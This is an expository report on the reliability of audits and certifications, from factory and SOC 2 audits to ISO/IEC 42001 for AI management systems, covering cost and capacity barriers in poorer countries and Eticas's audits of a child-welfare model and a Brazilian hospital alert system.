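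The best-known failure of a factory audit is the certification of Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi. The Italian certification body RINA issued the factory a certificate for SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. RINA had relied on a local company for the inspection. About three weeks later, on 11 September 2012, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. Locked doors and barred windows trapped many of the workers.

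In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, and RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths. Neither point makes the certificate look better, because people must be able to get out of a building however a fire starts, and a safety auditor can check whether they can. But an auditor is unlikely to find a locked exit on an announced visit, because a manager can unlock it beforehand. Talking to workers away from the factory would work better but take longer. Like the food outbreaks, this one disaster can't show how often auditors miss such things.

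### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for the audits required for an ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate or a SOC 2 report. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls. In March 2026 DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a Delve customer, alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms then signed them. Delve denies this.

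The main evidence was a set of draft reports, which customers learned about after someone at Delve left a spreadsheet of links public. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The 259 reports that covered a period of operation all contained the same test results, with the same word missing. According to these reports, the auditor could not test how any of the companies handled security incidents because none had had one. The companies had also made no significant changes in key staff and lost no customers whose data they would have had to delete.

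Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company does not issue reports. By its account, the software collects evidence, auditors review it through a dashboard, customers receive a draft report to edit, and licensed, independent auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Delve says similar wording is expected because customers adopt the same controls, and that its ready-made policies and board minutes are templates for customers to edit. The founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

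Templates can explain why the reports share wording, but they are a poor explanation for identical events at the companies. Even if each company had a 99 percent chance of going through its audit period without a significant change in key staff, all 259 would do so only about 7 percent of the time. However, Delve's chief executive described the leaked files as drafts. If they are, they might contain placeholder results that the auditor was supposed to replace. Comparing them with the signed reports would largely settle the matter.

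Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. According to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve promised to drop substandard audit firms from its network and offer customers free re-audits, and its chief executive said it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve thus conceded that some of the audits were poor, but not that it had committed fraud. Neither The Tech nor IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported a finding by a court or regulator.

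The writer also describes being a Delve customer, though nobody else has confirmed the account. The writer's company adopted policies that it knew to be inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. Delve cut its price during negotiation from $15,000 to $6,000, which was to include an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and 200 hours of simulated attacks on the company's systems. Even if the whole fee had gone to the simulated attacks, they would have cost only $30 an hour, a low price like those of the audits in Gujarat. Many of the company's business customers never opened the resulting report. Others asked for the results of the simulated attacks, which had never taken place, and the company lost several deals.

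If the allegations are accurate, some buyers took the document at face value, as Meyer and Rowan expected inspectors to do, while others found the problem with a single request. The allegations concern security, not AI management, but software companies sell similar help with ISO/IEC 42001. The firms with the most reason to buy it are those with few staff, which also have the least time to correct the templates.

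### Too few auditors to choose from

The World Bank counts fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards in Ethiopia, or less than one per million people, and 12,000 in Germany, or about 140 per million. These figures cover ISO standards generally, so the number who could audit an AI management system must be far smaller in both countries. The gap partly reflects demand, because German firms buy many more certificates.

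A shortage of auditors makes the reforms from Gujarat hard to copy. More than 30 audit firms were active there in each year of the experiment. A country with one qualified certifier can't assign auditors at random, and it can't easily send a new one to the same firm every few years, although Short and colleagues' results suggest that doing so helps. Using foreign auditors adds travel costs, which a client will want to keep down by shortening the visit. Foreign auditors may also need an interpreter to talk to loan officers, while the policies are probably already in English, so they are likely to spend even more of their time on the documents.

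### The rules for auditors of AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what a certification body must show to claim competence to audit against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, on the grounds that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge matters such as data quality, ethics and risk in AI systems. The standard places no duties on adopters such as the lender, and the firm being audited still hires and pays the certifier. It therefore addresses auditors' ability to recognise a paper system, but does much less about their willingness to do so.

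Certifiers did not wait for it. *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) gives the order of events. Its publisher, Tesseract Academy, is a consultancy that sells checks of such certificates. BSI's announcements confirm the last two dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, and certification can begin |
| September 2024 | The American accreditation body ANAB accredits its first certifier for the standard, Schellman |
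| December 2024 | The Dutch body RvA accredits BSI |
| July 2025 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006 |
| November 2025 | BSI announces its accreditation by the British body UKAS |
| March 2026 | BSI announces its accreditation by ANAB |

For about 19 months, companies could buy certificates for AI management before anyone had published the specific rules for issuing them. AWS announced its certificate during this period. Certifiers accredited at the time had to meet the more general requirements, and others had no accreditation for this standard. An early certificate may still rest on a thorough audit, perhaps by the same people who would do it today, but the buyer has less reason to assume so. Since certificates last three years, those from before July 2025 should expire or come up for renewal by the middle of 2028.

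BSI (2025) claimed to be the first certifier in the world with UKAS accreditation for the standard, and described a crowded market that raised questions of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. As an accredited certifier, BSI gains from such warnings, but the dates support its basic point. No certifier had UKAS accreditation for the standard in early 2025, so a British buyer offered a certificate then could not have insisted on it.

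### How a buyer can check a certificate

The investor in the hypothetical lender should start with the certificate number, which it can look up in IAF CertSearch, the global database. Johnston adds that subscribers can set alerts for changes in a certificate's status. According to Tesseract Academy, users can't list all the certificates from one certifier, so a buyer who has only the certifier's name can't browse for suspicious patterns. The investor should ask about a missing entry, but it proves little, especially for German certifiers, who have no duty to upload.

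Next, the investor should ask which body accredited the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, and when. Accreditation for ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 does not carry over. If the certifier was accredited in December 2025 and issued the lender's certificate in March 2025, the certificate was not accredited when issued. The certifier can supply its accreditation schedule, which lists the standards it may certify against. A public register may not be enough. Tesseract Academy searched more than 9,000 records in the UKAS register in August 2026, nine months after BSI's announcement, and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001.

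These checks reveal fake certificates and unqualified issuers. To learn what a genuine certificate covers, the investor needs its stated scope and the Statement of Applicability. The Statement would show, for instance, that the lender had excluded every monitoring control as "the vendor's job". A lender may hesitate to share the whole document, but it can at least list the controls it excluded.

The investor needs more than the certificate to find out whether the system works. IANS, a security research firm, advises companies to pick five to ten controls at random and confirm that current evidence exists for each. It also suggests asking whether the auditors designed their own tests, and whether the audit firm has business ties to the company that sold the compliance software. The investor could do a similar check on the lender in an afternoon by choosing two months from the past year, asking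 for each month's refusals by type of customer, and asking the loan manager what she changed as a result.

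## What holds weak adopters back: knowledge, money or demand

An honest auditor can report that a lender skipped four of its monthly reviews, but she can't make the lender hold them. The remedy depends on why the lender skipped them. At the hypothetical lender with 30 staff, the loan manager may not know how to read the model's error figures. Or the manager may know how but have no time, because the lender can't afford another employee. Or the lender may have the skill and the money, but skip the reviews because no investor, customer or regulator has ever asked about applicants it wrongly refused.

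ISO/IEC 42001 can help a manager who doesn't know what to check, but it can't provide more staff or find customers who will pay more for fair treatment of market traders. A government that misjudges which of these a firm lacks will waste its money. Free copies of the standard won't help a lender that is short of staff, and a subsidised certificate may last only as long as the subsidy, as happened with many lychee farmers in Madagascar.

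Firms with skilled staff also tend to have money and demanding customers, so ordinary surveys rarely separate the effects of knowledge, money and demand. Economists have run experiments in which they gave firms or farmers chosen by lottery something they lacked, then compared them with those not chosen. None of the experiments below tested an ISO standard, but some taught routines much like those that management system standards require.

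### Teaching factory owners to manage

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, worked with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. The firms averaged about 270 employees, yet their plants followed only about a quarter of 38 management practices. The practices covered factory operations, quality control, stock, staff and orders. They included recording defects by type, meeting daily to discuss them, and servicing looms before they broke down. A manager certified to ISO 9001 would recognise most of these practices.

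The researchers paid an international consultancy, which examined every plant in the experiment in the first month and recommended changes. The consultants then spent four more months in the plants picked by lottery, helping managers make the changes. A plant in this group received nearly 800 hours of consulting, about 50 times the 16 hours an auditor might spend at the lender. A control plant received fewer than 300 hours.

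Plants with the full programme increased their use of the 38 practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the control group. Their productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants than owners in the control group.

The control plants were in much the same position as a firm that buys a standard, because they learned what to change and then had to do it without help. Their 12-point gain is a rough upper limit on the effect of advice alone, since they might have made some of the changes anyway. A standard would probably do less, because the consultants had tailored their advice to each plant.

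Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was knowledge. Owners had never heard of some practices and doubted that others would be profitable. Lack of money is a weaker explanation, because the practices needed little new equipment. But the knowledge was expensive. The researchers paid about $75,000 for each plant in the full programme, after a large discount, and estimated that a firm hiring the consultants directly would have paid about $250,000.

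Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues revisited the plants nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few to other firms. Among the most common reasons given for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that directors lacked time.

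A management system standard should protect routines from such departures, because it assigns each routine to a named role and brings an auditor back every year. The Indian study couldn't test this, but it does show how much a routine depends on particular people, even in a firm with hundreds of employees. If one person resigned, the lender could have nobody left who understands the scoring model.

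Teaching firms in groups can improve their management for less money than teaching them one at a time. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 159 Colombian makers of car parts to individual consulting, consulting in small groups of firms, or a control group. Both kinds of consulting improved management practices by 8 to 10 percentage points, but the group version cost about a third as much. The firms that learned in groups also grew afterwards, while the evidence of growth after individual consulting was weaker. Ten small lenders that buy scores from the same vendor could share a consultant in this way, and could also take their complaints to the vendor together.

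Some evidence suggests that certification itself teaches management. AEA RCT Registry's *Striving of for Quality* (2026), the public plan for a trial in Rwanda, cites a study from Peru by Alfaro-Serrano (2019), which found that ISO certification was associated with a half-standard-deviation improvement in management practices. Unlike most research on certification, the study measured management practices, though it was not an experiment.

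### Hiring a specialist instead of training the owner

A small firm may be able to hire or outsource a skill it lacks instead of learning it. Anderson and McKenzie (2022), in *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*, tested this with 753 small Nigerian firms that lacked skills in finance and marketing. A lottery assigned each firm to classroom training for its owner, advice from a consultant, help hiring a worker who already had the skills, help outsourcing the work to a specialist, or a control group.

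Hiring and outsourcing both worked better than training. They worked at least as well as consulting and cost half as much. Firms that brought in specialists marketed themselves better online, introduced more new products and processes, and increased their sales and profits faster over two years.

For the lender, this suggests that a few days a year of a statistician's time would achieve more than an hour of slides for all its staff. ISO/IEC 42001 allows adopters to contract competent people. Nigerian firms could find accountants and marketers to hire, but someone who can test a credit model on local borrowers may be much harder to find, and a subsidy won't help if there is no one to hire.

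The lender also has less reason to pay for a statistician than a shop has to pay for a marketer. In the earlier invented example, the lender's model rejects about 290 reliable borrowers a year, and the lender loses $20 on each. A statistician who charged $1,000 a year would have to prevent 50 of those rejections each year to cover her fee. The lender might reasonably doubt that she would, even though each rejection could leave a trader without a season's stock.

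### What compliance costs

According to the key takeaways of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, compliance and certification can cost "as much as US$425,000 per firm" in low- and middle-income countries. Despite the wording, this figure is neither a maximum nor the price of an ISO certificate.

The number comes from Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson, who studied what firms in 16 developing countries spent to meet the technical rules of major importing countries. It is an average, as the World Bank's chapter on the economy also states, and includes fixed costs such as new investment. According to Wilson, the underlying survey covered 619 firms in 17 countries and asked about expenses such as redesigning products.

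The firms facing the $425,000 cost must have been large. Maskus and colleagues put that cost at about 4.7 percent of value added (roughly the value a firm adds to the materials it buys), which implies value added of about $9 million. The published version, *Do foreign product standards matter?* (2013), instead gives 4.7 percent of annual variable costs, so the figure should not carry much weight. The Rwandan firms that told the trial's researchers they wanted a certificate had average revenue of 247 million Rwandan francs, or about $170,000. A $425,000 bill would equal about two and a half years of their sales.

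Certificates cost much less. The World Bank collected prices for ISO 14001, mostly from the websites of certifiers and consultants. The offers don't all include the same services, so the prices are only a rough guide.

| Country | Price for a small firm | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $545 to $693 | Registration and certificate |
| Brazil | $1,096 to $1,800 | Certificate; consultants cost another $2,783 |
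| Viet Nam | $1,035 to $1,862 | Total, typically with consulting |
| Ethiopia | $700 to $5,000 | Certificate and help with implementation |
| Germany | About $3,000 | Total |
| United States | $5,000 to $8,000 | First certificate, under ten employees |

Changing how a firm operates is often the larger expense. The World Bank gives the example of a firm that must build a wastewater plant and raise wages before it can call itself sustainable. Repeated audits add to the cost. One Pakistani textile manufacturer reported spending about $75,000 a year on 15 sustainability standards and labels, or about $5,000 each, though many had similar requirements. A World Bank (2025) presentation puts the first-year cost of compliance for Pakistani makers of surgical instruments at up to €200,000.

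An AI management system does not require physical equipment such as a wastewater plant. The World Bank thinks firms can sell management system certification commercially because it depends on competent auditors rather than expensive laboratories. The lender's main cost would be staff time. If the loan manager spends one day a week on reviews, records and calls to refused applicants, a fifth of her salary goes to the management system every year, including after a donor has paid for the first certificate. Money can therefore be the obstacle even where the certification fee is modest.

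Fees also matter for a firm this small. By the earlier figures, the scoring model saves the lender about $23,000 a year. A certificate at the top Ethiopian price of $5,000 would take more than a fifth of one year's saving, not counting any surveillance audits.

### A buyer who pays for quality

Many Ugandan farmers sell maize that is damp, dirty or mouldy, although they could dry and sort it better. In *Market Access and Quality Upgrading*, Bold, Ghisolfi and colleagues (2022) ran four experiments to find out why. In one, they varied the quality of maize on sale to the usual local traders and found that better maize did not sell for a higher price, so farmers would have earned nothing extra by taking more care.

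The researchers then gave some farmers training in producing better maize and access to a buyer who paid a premium for it. These farmers invested more, produced more and earned more from farming. Training alone did not bring comparable gains. Farmers who received only training had learned how to produce better maize but had no buyer who would pay them more for it.

This is the clearest evidence that demand can be the obstacle. But the farmers with a buyer also had the training, so the experiment can't show the effect of a buyer alone. Some farmers might have worked out how to dry maize properly once it paid, while others might have given up after the buyer rejected their first sacks.

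Nespresso's supplier programme in Colombia shows what such a buyer has to offer. According to a study cited in the World Bank's chapter, coffee farmers had to invest an extra $297 per hectare and spend 11 cents more per kilogram on operations. They earned about $2.60 per kilogram, which the World Bank describes as a 10 percent gain in gross earnings over farmers outside the programme. If all of that gain came from the price, the premium was about 24 cents, leaving 13 cents per kilogram to repay the investment. A farm that harvested 1,000 kilograms per hectare would need a little over two years to recover its money, so a farmer who expected the buyer to leave after one harvest would be wise to decline.

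The World Bank argues that many producers in poorer countries are stuck at low quality because local customers mostly choose by price. Firms then hesitate to invest, particularly if credit and testing are also hard to get. The lender faces a worse problem than low prices, because the applicants its model wrongly refuses are not customers and can't reward it for improving.

### Rwanda's programme for small firms

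Zamukana Ubuziranenge ("striving for quality" in Kinyarwanda) is a program that tries to remove several obstacles at once. The Rwandan government created it in 2017, and the national standards body, the Rwanda Standards Board, runs it. The board's *About Zamukana Ubuziranenge (ZU) Program* describes the steps.

1. Staff from the board visit the firm and compare its practices with the relevant standard. They test its products in a laboratory where needed.
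2. They train the firm's employees in what the standard requires and the reason for each requirement.
3. They accompany the firm while it puts a system in place and moves from a lower to a higher level of maturity.
4. They assess the firm again to judge whether it is ready to apply for a certificate.

The certificate may be the S-Mark, a product mark recognised across the East African Community, or a management system certificate such as ISO 9001. The board says all these services, including certification, have been free for small firms since January 2025, unless a donor is already supporting the firm. The New Times' *Optimism for Rwandan business growth as govt slashes standardisation fees* (2025) instead reports that the charge varies by service, up to 100,000 francs (about $70) per company. Either way, the fee is no longer much of an obstacle.

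By June 2025 the programme had reached around 988 small firms and cooperatives, including 368 food businesses, 226 makers of soap and other chemical products, and 116 salons. "Reached" is a weak measure, because the total includes 33 cooperatives that received training in managing grants. The board does not say how many of the 988 got a certificate or still hold one.

There are no results yet on whether the programme works, but there are some on certification in Rwanda generally. *Striving for quality* (Bai, Bassi and colleagues, 2026) linked the board's certificates to tax records and compared firms before and after their first certificate with similar firms that never had one. Two years after certification, it estimated that revenue was about 35 percent higher and employment about 30 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Revenue per worker, a measure of productivity, did not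 clearly change.

Certified firms sold about 50 percent more to each business customer but did not find more of them. The gains came from product certificates, especially the S-Mark. Firms that held only ISO certificates for management systems showed no significant improvement, although there may have been too few of them to detect a small gain. One explanation is that customers can see a mark on a packet of flour but not a firm's management system.

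Demand fits this pattern too. *Q-Boost Strengthens SMEs for Regional and Global Trade*, from Germany's development agency GIZ, notes that African buyers rarely require ISO 9001 in trade between neighbouring countries. Bai and colleagues found signs that certified firms were more likely to export within sub-Saharan Africa, but no significant change in exports to the rest of the world. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard like ISO 9001, so a small firm that sells regionally should not expect the gains that came with the S-Mark.

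Bai and colleagues call their results suggestive. Before certification, the certified firms were already larger and far more likely to trade abroad than uncertified firms, and some outcomes had begun to diverge between the two groups.

Their trial of Zamukana Ubuziranenge should remove this selection effect. The plan is to enrol 600 eligible firms in three waves and choose half by lottery. The board will assess every firm's practices, and test products where relevant, before the lottery and again after the programme. If sales rise but the laboratory results do not, the certificate mostly signalled quality the firms already had. If the results improve too, the firms learned something. Training for the first wave was due to start in March 2026, and the trial runs until the end of 2029.

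The researchers and the board approached about 1,000 agricultural businesses for the first wave. When they registered the trial in March 2026, 149 had applied and more applications were still coming in. That early response of about 15 percent to an offer of free training, tests and certification suggests that money is not the only obstacle. Some owners may have doubted the offer or lacked the time. Others may have no customers who care about a certificate, since The New Times' *How standards can open global markets for African SMEs* reports that fewer than 1 percent of Rwanda's small firms export.

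### Thirteen AI projects with willing teams

The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of thirteen assessments that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe. Their organisation, Eticas, carried them out in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific between 2022 and 2026 with GIZ's FAIR Forward initiative. The systems assessed included a tool in Uganda that estimates coffee harvests from photographs, a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a chatbot for entrepreneurs in Ghana.

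Each assessment began with a survey and a discussion of scope. The assessors then examined the system for problems with bias, privacy, reliability, governance and security, and questioned the team in detail alongside local experts. Finally, they reported on risks and remedies and followed up. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call these light-touch assessments and do not count them as audits.

The teams shared their documents, code, training data and models, and the assessors found significant risks in every system. Most projects were at an early stage, when such risks are much easier to fix. For the Ugandan coffee tool, the assessors advised balancing the number of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before publishing any records.

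The developers of a service that gives farming advice in Kenya and India had technical skill, but their safeguards still had gaps. They had checked the service's answers against prepared questions and had people review sensitive topics. But they had no structured defence against users who try to manipulate the system with hidden instructions, and no plan for responding to AI incidents. Because several organisations supplied the data, the models and the service, it was also unclear who would correct bad advice once it reached a farmer.

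A team that followed every recommendation gained no certificate, no advantage in public procurement, no credit with a regulator and no better access to funding. Whether it made the changes depended on its own commitment and resources. The assessments show that outsiders can find cheap remedies, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report how many recommendations the teams carried out, so it is unclear whether practice changed.

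The teams probably cooperated partly because of demand from their funder. GIZ supported the projects and arranged the assessments, and few teams would refuse to show their code to an assessor their funder had chosen. The teams could also build AI systems, so they had more technical capacity than a lender that buys one.

### Whether capacity follows funded demand

From this record, Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue more broadly that the lack of AI evaluation in poorer countries is at root a funding problem, because "capacity follows funded demand". They expect local evaluators to appear if development banks and foundations make independent evaluation a condition of their grants and pay for it. They want funders to put the evaluation in the project's own budget, scale it to the system's power over people, and secure, before the results are known, the right to publish them.

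There is some historical evidence that rules can create a supply of people to check compliance. American securities law in the 1930s created the modern financial audit industry, and environmental rules attached to development loans created a profession of environmental assessors in countries that had none. These cases are weaker evidence on whether the organisations being checked learn to do better work.

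A requirement creates little demand for audits or certificates unless it is enforced. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring algorithms audited for bias every year, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite research in which fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered had published an audit. New York has no shortage of auditors or money. By contrast, many firms got the Cyber Essentials security certificate because they could lose British government contracts without it.

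The experiments support part of the claim. Trained Ugandan farmers did not produce better maize until someone paid for it, and few Rwandan firms rushed to accept free help. The Indian textile owners are a counterexample. They already had customers and competitors, but for years they did not adopt practices that would have raised their profits. Demand had not made them aware of what they were missing. They changed when consultants showed them how, but dropped half of the changes when managers left or directors ran out of time.

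Evidence from Nigeria supports a narrower version of this claim. Subsidies for hiring specialists quickly gave firms a capacity they lacked, because the specialists already existed. Where there are no such specialists locally, money will first go to people from abroad. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise this risk and ask funders to build and keep the ability to evaluate AI systems in the regions where those systems run.

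Their own cases show that demand for an evaluation, even when funded, can also end once the report is delivered. An international funder prompted an audit of a Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children. The auditors delivered their findings in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the work never published them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cannot say whether anyone acted on the recommendations.

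They also write that the hardest constraint they face is institutional, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem is funding. A landslide model helps only if someone can warn the village and move people out. In several projects, the institution lacked the mandate or the staff to act on the system's output. A grant condition can fund an evaluator to discover this in a few weeks, but hiring the staff, giving them authority and keeping them after the grant ends would take a budget that most evaluation clauses don't include.

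## Where AI differs from quality, security and food

Much of the evidence on older standards should apply to AI, because auditors who depend on their clients' fees have the same reason to be lenient whether they are checking food safety, pollution or AI credit scoring. Four differences could change the outcome: outsiders find it hard to inspect an AI system, the supplier usually controls the model, few tests fit local people and languages, and AI can now write the documents that the AI standard requires.

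### Certifying the organisation when the harm comes from the system

ISO 9001 doesn't certify products either, but a customer who doubts a certified workshop can measure its fittings, while a trader refused a loan because of a model's score can't see how other applicants were scored. Two Eticas audits of AI systems in Latin America show what checking such systems can reveal.

The institutions that commissioned one child-welfare audit never published its findings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard have since summarised them without naming the country. The audited model uses 280 variables about each child and the family, from seven official sources such as the census, school files and criminal records. The data covered 3.9 million children. Every month, child-protection offices in pilot municipalities receive alerts about children whose estimated risk is in the top 5 percent.

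No database records every violation of a child's rights, so the developers needed a stand-in for the model to predict. From five candidates, they chose entry into a programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict it best. Many children who suffer serious harm never enter such a programme. There may be no place for them, a judge may decide against it, or the agency may never hear of them. The model therefore finds children who resemble the agency's past cases.

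The developers reported a ranking score of 0.94, which means the model gives a child who was later separated a higher score than one who was not 94 times out of 100. But it detected only 73 percent of the separated children, so a caseworker who relied on it would miss about one in four.

The published figures also allow an estimate of how many alerts were correct, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not calculate. About 3 in 1,000 children are separated. If the 73 percent applies at the top-5-percent cut-off, 10,000 children would divide as follows.

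| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later separated | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Not separated | 478 | 9,492 | 9,970 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only about one in 23 of the flagged children would be a true case. That is still about 15 times better than picking 500 children at random, and the list could be useful if an alert leads to a friendly visit, but it would be dangerous as grounds for removing a child. The F1 score, the measure in the standard's example, would be about 0.08. With the same model, the ministry could have easily met a target of 0.9 for the ranking score or badly missed a target of 0.5 for F1.

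The developers also left 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information out of training and testing, but the model scored them anyway. It rated citizen children as high-risk 1.62 times as often as it did foreign children, probably because many migrant children have no national identification number and are poorly recorded. Indigenous children got higher risk scores than other children, even though the developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status.

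Scores also rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell. When the government announced the system, Eticas publicly warned that it would detect poverty, so its auditors found what they had expected. Poverty may also raise the real risk of separation, and without the original report, outsiders cannot check how much of the pattern is bias.

The other audit, of Robot Laura, is public. Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition may be getting worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. Its makers volunteered for the audit, according to the Inter-American Development Bank, which commissioned it. The auditors' report, the bank's *Robô Laura* (2021), is based on 2,874 patient records from one hospital in southern Brazil.

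Laura predicted that 31.2 percent of the men would die, and 17.4 percent did. It predicted that 26.2 percent of the women would die, and 12.3 percent did. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this overprediction as deliberate, since a system that raises more false alarms misses fewer deaths. Laura missed only 5 to 6 percent of deaths. But among patients aged 18 to 39, 19 of its 28 alarms about men were correct, compared with 11 of 28 about women.

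The auditors' own tables give little support for their conclusion that Laura underestimates the risk to young women. Laura missed one of the 12 women in that age group who died and one of the 20 men, so the comparison depends on a single patient. A smaller share of its alarms were correct for young women than for young men, which means that it overestimated young women's risk more often. Even skilled auditors with access to the data can conclude too much from one hospital.

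### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would have found

If the ministry and the Brazilian hospitals had held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and had competent auditors, the auditors would probably have found some of the problems, because these involve records the standard requires or people an auditor would interview.

| Finding | What the standard asks for | Would an audit have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The child-welfare model scores teenagers who were not in its training data | Records of the data, and use within the intended purpose | Probably, by comparing the two |
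| It predicts separation instead of harm | An assessment of how intended use affects individuals | Probably, if the auditor asked what the score stands for |
| Few alerts are true cases | A measure and a target that the adopter chooses | Only if the ministry had chosen to count false alarms |
| Indigenous children score higher | An assessment of effects on groups | Only the missing analysis, unless someone had compared the groups |
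| Hospital staff did not all know that Laura's accuracy varies by group | Information for people who use the system | Probably, in interviews with nurses |
| Laura's alarms are less reliable for young women | An assessment of effects on groups | Only if the hospital or supplier had done the count |

An auditor can establish that nobody compared results by group and refuse the certificate until somebody does. But a hospital could respond with a weak comparison, and the auditor would need some statistical training to object.

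This difference makes transfer harder, especially for an adopter that doesn't know which measure to choose. In one respect, though, AI is easier to check than food. The auditors of Robot Laura needed only seven facts about each patient: sex, age, ward, the predicted probability, the cut-off, the prediction and whether the patient died. A hospital clerk could export these to a spreadsheet and count the deaths the model failed to predict each month. This check wouldn't work for the child-welfare model, because a child whose suffering no agency notices never appears in the data as a missed case.

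### When the supplier controls the model

In the food trade, strong buyers check weak suppliers. The exporters who bought Kenyan vegetables, for example, told farmers what to spray and could refuse the crop. With AI, the weak firm is often the buyer. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it is expected to check that its suppliers fit its own approach to AI, although it may be one of their smallest customers.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how responsibility can get lost in such a chain. An academic centre on another continent helped develop the child-welfare model. When the documents are in one country, the training process in a second and the children in a third, everyone involved can truthfully say that the duty belongs to someone else. A government has little leverage if its country hosts none of the computers and is a small part of the supplier's market.

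A small user still decides whether to use the system, for which decisions, who may overrule it, and what to record about the results. It can often set the cut-off score too. Each hospital that uses Robot Laura negotiates its own alert thresholds, and the audited hospital's cut-off, 0.069, mostly reflected how many alerts the staff could handle. The auditors advised explaining to staff that a patient who scores 0.068 is in about the same danger as one who scores 0.070.

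The invented lender with 30 staff can do something similar without understanding the model. The model rejects about 48 of its 400 applications a month, half of them from people who would have repaid. A loan officer who spent 20 minutes reviewing each rejected file would need two working days a month. She could approve some of the reliable traders the model rejected, and her notes would show which kinds of applicant it misjudges.

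The lender can also decide in advance how to stop using the model. Many better-equipped organisations seem not to have done this. In a poll of more than 3,400 professionals by ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security specialists, 56 percent did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39 percent did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI systems down. ISACA sells training in AI risk, so it benefits from this finding, but the respondents' jobs involve controlling technology, so they could be expected to know. The lender can switch off its model easily only if its loan officers still know how to judge applications themselves.

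A large provider's certificate can help with part of the supplier check. AWS's certificate covers four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Bedrock gives other companies access to AI models to build into their own products. If the lender's vendor uses Bedrock, the certificate means that auditors have examined how Amazon manages that service, which the lender could not do itself.

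The certificate doesn't cover what the vendor built on the certified service, such as the data it adds, the instructions it gives the model or the way it turns answers into credit scores. It also doesn't cover the lender's cut-off or its treatment of the people refused. A vendor that advertises "ISO 42001 certified AI" may mean only that it rents a certified service. The lender should ask whose certificate it is and which services it lists, and check its own loans whatever the answer.

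Donors' help can add to this dependence. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that offers programmes in poorer countries grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome its ambition but worry that many services will depend on one company's model and on tests that company wrote. If the credits run out and a clinic has to switch to a cheaper model, its earlier tests will no longer apply.

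Supplier control makes transfer harder, but less so for monitoring an AI system than for repairing it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard regard the AI "black box" as largely a myth, because an evaluator mostly needs data on what happened to people. They are right when the question is whether a system treats some people worse than others. But finding out why, and fixing it, usually requires access to the model, which only the supplier can give.

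### Missing tests and changing models

A laboratory in Nairobi can test for *Salmonella* in the same way as one in Chicago. Tests of AI systems are harder to transfer between places, because the results depend on the people and languages a system is used with. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that most test sets are in English and a few other widely used languages. Few or none exist for most African languages or for regional varieties of Spanish and Portuguese, so a system can pass every test its auditor has and still work badly for its users.

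The best evidence they cite comes from three academic audits of commercial services in India, two on face recognition and one on speech. In all three, services that did well on Western tests did markedly worse on Indian faces or voices. The speech audit also found that poor labelling of the test recordings could distort the results, so a country can't assume that the cheapest local test is reliable.

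Some local tests are easy to make, though. Suppose the lender introduces a chatbot that answers borrowers' questions in their own language. The lender's loan officers could write down 50 questions that customers have asked, agree on the right answers, and test the chatbot on them before anyone else uses it. If it gets 45 right, its true success rate on such questions is probably between 79 and 96 percent. That is a rough estimate, but the test would reveal a chatbot that regularly gives the wrong repayment date, which a supplier's English test could not do.

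The same questions would be useful again when the supplier changes the model, which may happen many times during a certificate's three years. Adopters must reassess their risks after a significant change, but the lender can't do this if it doesn't know about the change.

The lender could check whether the vendor has changed its credit model by running the same 1,000 old loan files through the system every month. If nothing has changed, every score should match last month's, so even one different score is a reason to call the vendor. A clerk can do this without knowing any statistics, and it is perhaps the closest thing in AI to the chlorine strip used to test a wash tank.

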